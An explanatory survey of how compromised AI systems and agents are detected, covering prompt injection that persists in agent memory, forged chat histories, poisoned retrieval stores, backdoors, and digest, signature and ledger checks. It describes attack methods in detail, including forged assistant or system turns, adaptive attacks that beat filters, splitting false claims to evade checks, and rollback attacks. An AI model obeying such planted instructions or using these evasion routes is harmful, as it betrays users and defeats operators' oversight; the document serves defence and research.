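# Detecting a compromised AI system after prevention has failed

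## What a compromise is and where it can persist

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and generates further text. Companies build chatbots, search assistants and agents around such models. An agent is a program in which the model can also call tools, such as a function that sends an email. Attackers often try to misuse these systems through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it was given as data. Most defences inspect, mark or separate incoming text before the model acts on it, but they sometimes fail.

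An AI system is compromised when an attack has changed what it stores, what it has learned or what it does. Detecting a compromise means finding it from the traces the attack left in stored text, trained weights or the log of the system's actions.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory (the notes that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones), describes a simple case. An agent that handles a user's mail receives an email that falsely presents "forward outgoing invoices to this address" as the user's own preference. An agent without memory that falls for this may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has dropped out of its input. A filter on incoming mail doesn't help by then, because the new mail is harmless.

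### How a system assembles its input

The invoice case depends on the fact that the model itself keeps no record between calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's service works the same way by default, and its guide *Using the Messages API* says the developer has to send the full conversation history with each request.

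The application around the model rebuilds the model's entire input at every turn. It starts with the system instructions, in which the developer has set out the model's job, and adds the stored conversation so far. If the system has a retrieval store, which is a document collection that it searches, the application adds passages that match the current request. It does much the same with agent memory, then adds the user's current message. The model receives all of this as one long text and produces either an answer or a tool call. After a tool call, the application runs the tool, appends the result and calls the model again.

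Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, write the core of this in two lines:

C(t) = A(H(t), P(t))
r(t) = M(C(t))

At turn t, the application's assembly step A combines the stored history H(t) from before that turn with the current prompt P(t) to form the context C(t), which the model M turns into the response r(t). Apart from what training put into its weights, the model has only C(t) to work from. If someone changes H(t), the model responds as though the changed conversation had taken place, and it has no copy of its own to check it against. According to Anthropic's guide, developers may write the earlier assistant messages in a request themselves, so a message under the assistant's name is not evidence that the model produced it.

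A partial exception is a beta option in which the Anthropic service keeps the conversation, so later requests carry only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and the service deletes it within an hour of its last use. The record is still stored in the service around the model, not in the model itself.

Agent memory can carry text from one session into the input of later ones. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the system searches memory before each session and puts what it finds in front of the user's request. When the session ends, it writes new notes from the session record, which includes tool results such as the text of an email the agent opened. A sentence from an email opened in session 3 can therefore become a note and appear in the input of session 30 without any change to the weights.

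### Four places where the invoice instruction could sit

Each part of the input that outlasts a single turn is a place where a compromise can persist, and the weights are one more. (The system instructions also last, but Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, count the developer who writes them among the trusted parties, as most of this literature does.)

A planted entry is text that an attacker got into a memory or a retrieval store. The original case is agent memory, where the entry might be a note that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. The entry's wording can change after it arrives, since many memory systems use a language model to rewrite, merge or summarise their notes. It is also not always readable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its memory as a matrix of numbers,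 where correcting a fact requires evidence about which update put it there.

Suppose instead that the attacker can edit the conversation history. They add an earlier turn to the stored transcript in which the user asked for the forwarding and the assistant agreed, and the application resends that turn with every request. Many deployed chatbots have allowed this kind of edit. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 third-party chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 public websites. Eight of them, used on about 8,000 of the sites, sent the message history from the visitor's browser without checking its integrity, so a visitor could submit a conversation that never happened. Forged histories made the chatbots three to eight times as likely to do things their owners had not intended, such as writing code.

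In a retrieval store, the instruction would sit in a document, such as a page on accounting procedure, and the system would retrieve it whenever someone asked about invoices. Attackers often don't need to break in to plant it. Kaya and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 plugins had tools, such as web scrapers, that feed website text to the chatbot without separating the owner's text from text by outsiders, such as customer reviews. About 13% of the e-commerce sites in their sample had already exposed their chatbots to third-party text, though this does not mean that anyone had planted instructions in it.

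The training data and the weights are the hardest places to inspect. Fine-tuning, which is further training on an organisation's own examples, changes the weights. If the company in the example fine-tunes its model on transcripts of past sessions, some of which show the agent forwarding invoices, the model may learn to forward invoices without a note prompting it. Deleting the note, the document and the forged turn would then not remove the behaviour. If the learned behaviour appears only on a particular input, it is called a backdoor, and that input is its trigger.

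### Attempt, write, wait, harmful act

An attack that leaves something behind has four stages: the attempt, the write, the wait and the harmful act. In the attempt, the hostile email reaches the system. The write succeeds when some version of the email's content enters memory, history, a retrieval store or the weights, and the system is compromised from then on. During the wait, the content does nothing visible. A stored instruction at this stage is a dormant instruction, and a later event, here a request to send an invoice, activates it. The harmful act is the forwarding. Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory into six phases (write, store, retrieve, execute, share and forget), but they also conclude that the planting is over before the later act begins, so a detector that examines single turns cannot observe both.

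*MemoryDojo* shows that an agent can be compromised before it does anything harmful. In 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, Yang and colleagues placed one hostile text in one tool result in the first session, then let the agent go on with ordinary tasks. They repeated this for five memory systems, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The agent carried out the attacker's objective in the first session in only 21% to 25% of runs. Yet in four of the five memory systems, an exact copy, paraphrase or fragment of the text was in memory afterwards in about 98% or 99% of runs. In the fifth, Mem0, the figure was 61%. A person watching the agent's behaviour in the first session would have seen no harm in roughly three-quarters of runs, even though the system was compromised in most of them.

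The results depended heavily on the memory system. Graphiti, which stores facts as a graph, returned planted content in 33% of later sessions, and the agent acted on the attacker's objective in 8% of them. For A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, the figures were 90% and 21%. The gap between storing planted content and acting on it is what matters for detection. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect weakened with distance for four of the systems, but with Letta the agent still acted on the planted instruction in about 15% of sessions more than 30 sessions later. These tasks were sandboxed, and the rates in a real office could be quite different.

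Each kind of detector has evidence of only some of these moments.

| Detector | Attempt | Write | Wait | Harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-side defence | yes | no | no | only if it also screens text coming out of storage |
| Digest check: recomputes a short value that changes if the stored text changes | no | yes, if the change bypassed the normal route | yes, on the same condition | no |
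| Provenance check: looks up where a text came from, who wrote it and when | no | yes, if the origin is missing or false | yes, on the same condition | no |
| Scan of stored entries or trained weights | no | no | yes | no |
| Trajectory monitor: follows the ordered record of an agent's steps, chiefly its tool calls | no | only if the log includes memory writes | no | yes |
| Replay test: runs the system again with one item removed, to see whether the harmful output disappears | no | afterwards, by working back | no | needs it as a starting point |

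The conditions in the table matter a great deal. A digest check would miss the invoice note, because the agent wrote the note by the normal route and nobody has altered it since. Giovanny and colleagues make this point formally. A digest certifies that the history is what the system stored, and a system can correctly store a false statement.

Trajectory monitors have a different gap. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) shows that a log of tool calls records a memory being read only if the agent fetches that memory through a tool. In many designs, the surrounding software inserts the relevant notes automatically, so the log contains the outgoing email with the invoice but not where the address came from. Operators can close this gap by logging the software's retrievals as separate events, which standard monitoring tools already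 support.

### An alarm, the responsible item, or the extent of the damage

"Detection" can mean raising an alarm or identifying the cause. An alarm shows the operator that something is wrong, for instance that the agent has just sent an invoice to an unfamiliar address, but not what to delete. With only an alarm, the operator must either wipe the whole memory, including useful notes, or leave the malicious instruction in place. Some methods are therefore designed to identify the note that contains the instruction and, ideally, the email it came from.

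Deleting the right entry may not be enough, because the system can write new entries based on a planted one. For example, if a planted note leads the agent to forward an invoice and the system then writes a note about that session, two notes now support the practice. Yang and colleagues found that, depending on the memory system, between 18% and 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least some of it from entries other than the original ones. Lin and colleagues list raw dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores among the places where copies survive after someone deletes the visible entry. They also report a study of an agent that distilled reusable skills from its own past work. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

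The extent of the damage thus includes both what else in the system now carries the instruction and what the agent has already done because of it. Deleting the instruction does not bring back the invoices already sent, so an operator also needs a log of the agent's actions since the instruction was stored.

### Three rates and a rule for zero

Take a detector running over 1,000 sessions, with invented numbers:

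| Kind of session | Sessions | Sessions with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempt, successful | 40 | 30 |
| Attack attempt, failed | 60 | 6 |
| Harmless | 900 | 18 |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Its denominator needs to be stated, because the rate is 75% among successful attacks (30 of 40) but 36% among all attempts (36 of 100). The 75% figure is more relevant to finding compromises, because a failed attempt leaves no compromise to find. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 18 of 900, or 2%.

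"Success" also needs a careful definition. In the A-MEM runs described above, the attack succeeded 99% of the time if success means a trace in memory, 25% if it means an immediate harmful act, and 46% if it means at least one harmful act in a later session.

A detection rate is also of little use without the false-positive rate. Leong examined 289 successful attacks on agents that fetched their memories through a tool, and in every one the agent retrieved something from memory before it sent data out. A rule that raised an alarm whenever an agent did this would have caught them all. But an agent that looks up a colleague's address and writes to her takes the same steps, and in a test with 13 models and 4,160 runs the rule's false-positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. The share of a detector's alarms that are real (its positive predictive value) also depends on how common attacks are.

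Some detectors raise no false alarms in testing, but their true false-positive rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Giovanny and colleagues use this bound for their digest check. If the detector in the table had raised no alarms in all 900 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.33%, or 33 false alarms a day in a system with 10,000 harmless sessions a day.

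The 3/n rule applies to any count of zero, provided the trials are independent. Leong reports that where the software inserted memories automatically, the retrieval pattern appeared in 0 of 141 successful attacks. Treating these as 141 independent trials puts the upper bound on the pattern's rate at 2.65% (Leong's formula is slightly more cautious than 3/n, which gives 2.1%). But the trials were repetitions of a few scenarios and fell into nine clusters. Counted by cluster, the upper bound is 29.9%. When repeated runs of a scenario tend to produce similar results, n should be closer to the number of scenarios than to the number of runs.

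## How input-side defences work and how attacks get past them

An input-side defence must handle the invoice email before the agent acts on it. Some defences score the text or mark it as data, and others rely on a model that has learned to ignore instructions in data. A separate group lets the text in but restricts what it can influence.

### Classifiers that score incoming text

A classifier scores a piece of text, such as an email or a web page, for how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the application blocks the text. Most classifiers are small language models trained on harmless texts and known attacks. They are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change.

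Classifiers can do badly on text unlike their training examples. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested two public classifiers on 284 attacks and 177 harmless texts in English, Kurdish and Arabic. In English, Protect AI's classifier caught 44.6% of the attacks and flagged 2.1% of the harmless texts. It flagged 97.6% of the attacks and 97.5% of the harmless texts in Kurdish, and 74.4% and 75.0% in Arabic, so its alarms in those two languages carried almost no information. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 raised no false alarms, but it caught only about 1% of the attacks in each language.

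### Delimiters and spotlighting

Another approach is to show the model which part of its input is data. In the simplest version, the application puts a marker before and after the untrusted text, and the system instructions tell the model not to obey anything in between. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls this delimiting, and uses the name spotlighting for it and two stronger methods. In datamarking, the application replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual character, so the marking runs through the whole text. In encoding, it converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

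Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%, but encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks. They advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the format can imitate it.

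Spotlighting may not teach a model what to distrust. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the word fragments in which the model reads the attack, and would probably work less well in some languages.

Rassul and Rashid tested delimiting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read planted attacks while doing simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With 512 runs per model in each condition, the attack success rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2% on Llama 3.3, stayed at 7.2% on DeepSeek-V3 and rose from 10.0% to 13.3% on GPT-4o-mini. The rise could be due to chance, but there was no general halving like the one Hines and colleagues found.

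### Known-answer checks

A known-answer check tests incoming text on a separate model before the main model receives it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, Data Sentinel, in which the application asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text that follows, then appends the incoming text. If the detector doesn't repeat the word, the text has presumably diverted it, and the application flags the text. The developers fine-tuned the detector to be especially sensitive to such diversions.

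The check measures only whether the text disrupts the test task, so a text can pass if it does not disrupt that task but changes how the main model does its real job. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel in every case they tried.

MELON, a related defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results rather than the user. Rassul and Rashid cite a false-positive rate of 9.28% for MELON and about twice the computation. MELON may miss hostile text that takes effect only in the real run.

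### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

Databases had a similar problem when commands and data arrived in one string, and the most robust fix was to send the two separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The application passes the developer's prompt and the data separately to a front end, which joins them with reserved markers and removes any copies of those markers from the data. The model then has to learn to follow only the prompt.

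Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on ordinary training examples, leaving half of them unchanged. Most of the others had an extra instruction in the data, either on its own or after a fake answer that made the original task look finished. The correct response in these examples ignored the extra instruction.

StruQ cut the success rate of an attack that imitates the real markers from 96% to 0% on both models, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Part of that drop came from the filter, which removes the text this attack relies on. Two automated attacks that adapted the text to each task succeeded more often, at rates of 9% and 58% on Llama and 36% and 56% on Mistral. StruQ's training examples used instructions unrelated to the task, and the training did not fully carry over to instructions that fitted the task. In the database fix, the software enforces the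 separation, but in StruQ the model learns it from examples and may not always follow it.

### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues argue that most defences looked strong because their developers tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. They tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence. In the automated versions, a program proposed hostile texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve its next attempts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

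Two of the 12 defences dealt only with users who try to make a model misbehave. The results for the other ten were:

| Defence | Type | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
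| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Known-answer check | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Rassul and Rashid cite the study by Nasr and colleagues as showing that attacks beat all 12 defences more than 90% of the time, but the table shows exceptions. The rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence.

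A real attacker may have fewer resources than the automated attacks, which had large computing budgets and, against classifiers, also received the detector's confidence score. Someone sending an email wouldn't normally see that score. But the human participants had only limited feedback and still broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios, they collectively succeeded in all of them, compared with 69% for the automated search. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50% throughout. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth using because they stop some unsophisticated attacks, but the results undermine the assumption that a system behind such a filter will stay uncompromised.

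### How far models' own resistance has improved

Many injections now fail against models that have no added defence. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to o4-mini. Attacks diverted the agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. On AgentDojo, Rassul and Rashid found that attacks on undefended models succeeded between 0% (GPT-5-mini) and 10% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. On the older InjecAgent benchmark, fewer than 1% of the attacks still worked.

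Some of this improvement is specific to old attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tests a recent model on a selection of existing test cases and on newly generated ones. None of the existing cases succeeded, even without a defence, but 17.5% of the new ones did. In *MemoryDojo*, the immediate success rate was 21% to 25%. So a recent model may resist nearly every attack in a published test set and still follow roughly one in six to one in four newly written injections. Neither test let the attacker adapt the way Nasr and colleagues did.

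Elsewhere in their paper, Rassul and Rashid count 129 successful attacks in 512 runs on GPT-4o-mini and 125 in 512 runs on GPT-5-mini. That is about a quarter of the runs for each model, so the rates of 10% and 0% may be based on a stricter definition of success.

A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by ignoring text it should have read. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes models that read an injected passage as data from models that ignore it, and finds that models often become safer by ignoring more. An agent that skips a suspicious paragraph in a contract has resisted the injection, but its summary of the contract may be wrong.

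### What a better filter would still miss

A filter has to accept or reject a text before anyone knows what the text will lead to. A company's accountant and a thief could use the same words to ask for invoices to be sent to a new address. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful, so the classifiers could have caught them only by blocking more legitimate text.

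Giovanny and colleagues argue that no filter outside the model can catch every injected instruction without false positives. To find out what a text does to the model, the filter would have to run the model on it, and the attack could then interfere with that run. They call the argument informal, and it gives a reason to expect errors but no estimate of how many. The defeats of Data Sentinel and MELON are consistent with it.

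A filter on incoming text also misses any change made directly to stored data. Giovanny and colleagues classify an attack by the component that would have to be unchangeable for the attack to fail. For a forged turn in a conversation, that component is the stored history, so even a perfect filter on new messages wouldn't help. The operator could filter the whole assembled input, but a forged turn may contain no instruction and only record that the user approved the new invoice address last week. If the attacker has changed the model's weights, the input may contain no hostile text at all.

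### Designs that restrict what untrusted text can influence

The main response to these failures is to prevent hostile text from causing harmful actions, so that the system doesn't need to recognise it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the untrusted data, and it writes a program to carry out the request. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as a client's name in an email, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. An instruction in the email can't add a step because the program has already been written. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before every tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their origins to decide whether to allow the call.

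The quarantined model may still supply a bad value, so the defence depends heavily on the policy. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the label "untrusted" follows the address to the policy check, but the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted. The CaMeL policies in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) also require the recipient to come from a trusted field, which would stop the invoice attack if the new address came from the hostile email.

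FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches labels to all data. If the system derives z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people allowed to read something, and the combined label keeps only those on both lists.

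FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the planning model by storing them in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as bank transfers. CaMeL doesn't let the planning model open variables, because its plan cannot depend on what the tool results contain.

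On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, there were none against either. The guarantee thus comes from the checks, and the purpose of the hidden variables is to let the agent finish more tasks under them. The share of tasks completed without an attack shows the cost:

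| Simulated environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But part of the loss is inherent, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

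Estimates of CaMeL's effect on utility vary widely. Rassul and Rashid cite a fall in completed tasks from 84% to 77%. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but a utility of only 27.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a second model to check each tool result for injections, let through 7.5% of attacks and had a utility of 90%. The percentages for the new cases are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests there were about 40 cases, so the security difference between the two defences could be only two attacks.

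CaMeL also needs more preparation than a filter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any output. Plans for agents that operate a computer are much longer, averaging 41 tool calls in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), compared with about 5 on AgentDojo.

Kolluri and colleagues accept that such designs can cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because it lets the undefended agent act freely, whereas many real agents ask a person to approve each consequential action. If no approvals are available, an ordinary agent with the o3-mini model completes 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completes 50.1%. A version of FIDES whose planning model is given the policies completes 59.1%. The argument is strong for companies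 that already require approvals, but weaker where agents run without them.

The guarantee covers only actions that the policy describes. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could still make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the agent would send it. Adapting the designs to new settings can also weaken them. *INFUSE* (2026) applied a simplified CaMeL-style check, not the full system, to agents that type free-form shell commands and found almost no change in attack success.

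Both designs also treat the user's messages as trusted. If someone forges a user turn in the stored history, the system would presumably label it trusted, and the policy would allow actions based on it. A similar problem arises when an agent reads an untrusted email and writes a note about it, unless the system stores the email's untrusted label with the note.

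## Checking whether stored conversation history has been rewritten

Since designs such as CaMeL and FIDES would trust a forged user turn, the application has to check the stored history itself.

### Why a forged turn works

Every message in a model's input has a role. System messages carry the developer's instructions, user messages come from the person typing, assistant messages are the model's earlier replies, and tool messages contain tool results. AI companies train their models to give system messages the most authority and to be more suspicious of user and tool messages. This training helps only if the roles are correct. Kaya and colleagues note that changing one word in the transcript, from "user" to "system", gives an attacker's instruction the developer's authority, and that the training doesn't prepare models for such a change. A forged assistant message makes it look as if the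 model has already agreed to something. Because the model's task is to continue the conversation, it will probably stay consistent with what it appears to have said.

All eight plugins that sent an unchecked history from the visitor's browser accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. Kaya and colleagues tested forged messages on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. The chatbots revealed their system instructions 1% of the time when asked without a forged message, 56% of the time with a forged system message, and 55% of the time with a forged assistant message.

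The three- to eight-fold increase in injection success is an overall figure, and the effect varied by task. In controlled tests on 11 commercial models from 2024 and 2025, the attacker tried to make a sales chatbot write code. When the system instructions were loosely worded, the attack succeeded in 10% of runs with an ordinary user message and 59% with a forged assistant message. When the instructions prohibited coding, the rates were 0% and 15%. Forging increased success less when the goal was to send a malicious link through a notification tool, because ordinary user messages already succeeded in about 37% of runs.

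The website owners had little chance of noticing because none of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its dashboard. The plugins also logged the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had replaced it. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the most popular plugin moved its message handling to a server. Another plugin's developers replied that some of its features depend on editing messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery but remains vulnerable.

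Storing the history on a server keeps website visitors from editing it, but not someone who gets into the database.

### A digest check over three turns

A digest check can detect a change in the database. The application passes the history through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing one character gives a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If H(t) is the stored history before turn t, the application stores

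d(t) = SHA-256(H(t))

when it saves the history. It recomputes the value when it next loads the history and raises an alarm if the two differ. Here is how this would work in the invoice case, with invented four-character digests:

| Moment | Stored history | Stored digest | Recomputed digest | What the application does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of turn 1 | User asks which invoices are due, assistant lists two | 7c1e | | Stores the digest and a clean copy |
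| Start of turn 2 | Unchanged | 7c1e | 7c1e | Continues |
| End of turn 2 | User asks for a reminder on Friday, assistant agrees | b204 | | Stores a new digest and a new copy |
| Before turn 3 | Attacker inserts an exchange in which the user asks for invoices to go to a new address | b204 | | Nothing, as no check is running |
| Start of turn 3 | Contains the forged exchange | b204 | 51fa | Discards the history, restores the copy and logs the event |

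The application needs the clean copy because nobody can reconstruct a text from its digest. It also has to write the history in the same format each time, or a harmless difference, such as two fields in a different order, will raise an alarm.

A single digest shows that something changed but not where. *AuditWeave* (2026), a system for keeping audit records, links the entries in a chain to solve this. The digest of entry i is computed from its content mᵢ, its position and the digest before it:

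dᵢ = SHA-256(i, mᵢ, dᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes, inserts, deletes or reorders an entry, the digests no longer match from that point on, so the first mismatch shows where the change was made.

### Attackers who can also replace the digest

An attacker who can write to the history may also be able to write to the digest. Giovanny and colleagues ran 20 sessions in which the attacker changed the history and then stored a new digest of the changed version, and the check missed the change in all 20.

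One solution is a keyed digest, which the application computes from the history and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid digest for a changed history. Kaya and colleagues recommend something similar for chatbot plugins, where the server would sign each genuine message with a secret. The browser could then keep sending the history, but the server would reject forged messages.

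Signatures are also useful for records that are supposed to change. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, describes an agent memory in which every note has a weight w that affects how often the system retrieves it. The system adjusts the weight according to whether using the note led to good or bad results:

w′ = w · exp(0.2 · j), where j = tanh(sum of the outcomes, each +1 or −1)

The system keeps each note's weight between 0.1 and 3.0. If a note with weight 1.0 has had one bad outcome, its new weight is 0.859. An attacker could instead edit the database and set a planted note's weight to 3.0 so that it came up more often. To distinguish legitimate changes from such edits, the system signs each legitimate one. The signature covers the customer, the note, the old and new weights, and a digest that links to the record of the change, so it is invalid for any other note or weight. Each change also links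 to the one before it. Across 20 changes, Saidi measured a median delay of 4.9 milliseconds and about 966 bytes of storage per change.

These are public-key signatures, so an outside reviewer can check them without being able to create new ones. The follow-up, *MutMem-V2* (2026), has two separate verification programs, written in different languages, that agreed on all 72 test cases. Their agreement makes a programming error in either one less likely, but both could share a design flaw.

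Signatures don't prevent a rollback, in which the attacker restores an older version of the data along with its genuine signature. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's memory file names an outside service as the approved reviewer for software changes. The company later revokes the approval for confidential changes, and the attacker puts the old file back. The old file's content and signature are both genuine, so inspecting them reveals nothing wrong, and the agent sends a confidential change to the outside service.

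Jin and colleagues store the latest digest in an append-only ledger, a list that the system can add to but whose past entries nobody can alter unnoticed. The ledger runs on several computers separate from the agent's machine, with hardware that isolates it from other software. Before each round of planning and action, the system recomputes the digest of the agent's memory and tool descriptions and compares it with the newest ledger entry. If they differ, the agent doesn't proceed.

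In ten rollback attempts, the agent with the ledger never leaked the confidential text. An unprotected agent leaked it all ten times, as did an agent using MemLineage, which signs its memory entries. A defence that pins the digests of approved tool descriptions stopped all ten attempts to change a tool description after approval, but none of the rollbacks. Jin and colleagues designed both the ledger and the tests, and ten attempts is few, but MemLineage's failure follows from how signatures work.

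| Check | Attacker edits only the history | Attacker also replaces the digest | Attacker restores an old version with its valid digest or signature | Attacker gets text in by the normal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digest | detects | misses | misses | misses |
| Keyed digest | detects | detects if the key is safe | misses | misses |
| Chain of signed changes | detects | detects if the key is safe | detects only if the latest link is also stored elsewhere | misses |
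| Ledger on separate machines | detects | detects | detects | misses, but helps with recovery |

The ledger helps with recovery because it shows which states the system has been in and in what order. When a prompt injection entered through an ordinary tool result, the ledger did not flag it, but the system could still return to its last clean state in every trial. Recovering this way requires someone to identify the last clean state first.

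The checks seem to add only modest delay, although the estimates are hard to compare. Jin and colleagues report that coding tasks took 2% to 7% longer, after removing variation in the model's response time. Giovanny and colleagues measured a median slowdown from their own checks of 11.6% (about half a second per turn) on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and 13.8% (about three seconds) on GLM-4.5-Air, which exceeded the 5% limit they had set in advance. But computing a digest takes microseconds, and they compared their defended runs with repeats of the same prompts sent later to the same online services. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from variation in the services, or from faster responses to repeated prompts.

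### The coverage theorem and its premises

Giovanny and colleagues try to state exactly what such checks can guarantee. They divide attacks into three layers according to what the attacker has to change:

| Layer | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A rewritten earlier turn | Digest check |
| Content | A fake accounting policy among the retrieved documents | Provenance check, which compares each text's source, role and time with a registry of expected sources |
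| Instruction | A current prompt that orders the model to accept a false claim | Filter that looks for such orders |

According to the coverage theorem, the system blocks every attack on the storage and content layers and raises no false alarms. The theorem assumes that the attacker can write to the history, the content or the prompt, but not to the stored digests or the registry, and has no access to keys or the model's internals. It also assumes that each attack makes a single unauthorised change to one component in one turn, and that no two histories have the same digest. For the content layer, the falsification must also be visible in the provenance record, so the theorem does not cover false text from a genuine source that has been hacked.

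The main test of the storage layer used 15-turn conversations on ten topics, such as basic arithmetic and the chemical formula of water. After four ordinary turns, the test software replaced the model's fourth answer in the stored history. The digest check detected all 126 rewrites on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini. It raised no alarms in 600 conversations with unchanged history, so by the 3/n rule the false-positive rate is at most 0.5%. It also detected all 40 altered memories in a simulation of agents passing memories to each other.

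The theorem does not cover attacks that consist of several parts. Giovanny and colleagues ran 120 sessions in which they split a false claim into pieces that each looked harmless, and none of the three checks raised an alarm. In 80 sessions, the pieces were separate statements that supported each other. Gemini accepted the false conclusion in 19.5% of turns with three pieces, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM accepted it in 17.7% of turns with six pieces. The other 40 sessions used forged reasoning, which neither model ever accepted, so the missing alarms did no harm. Attackers can split a claim across entries in an agent's memory in the same way.

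### How much follows from the definitions

The result for the storage layer follows almost entirely from the definition of a digest. If any change to the text changes the digest, comparing digests will detect any change. The 252 detected rewrites show that the software works as intended, but they add little evidence for the theorem. The second model adds even less, because the check does not use the model's output. For example, in one of the two sets of rewrites in the test scripts, the replacement answer for the arithmetic topic is correct (1 + 1 is 2), and the false claim is in the user's next question. The digest check still raises an alarm because it responds to every edit.

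The result for the content layer is close to circular, because the theorem covers only falsifications that show up in the provenance record, and those are the ones a check of that record can find. The test of split claims also could not have raised any alarms, because it used only pieces that no check would flag. The test's design did not determine how often the models would accept the conclusion, and the rates stayed below the 50% threshold Giovanny and colleagues had set.

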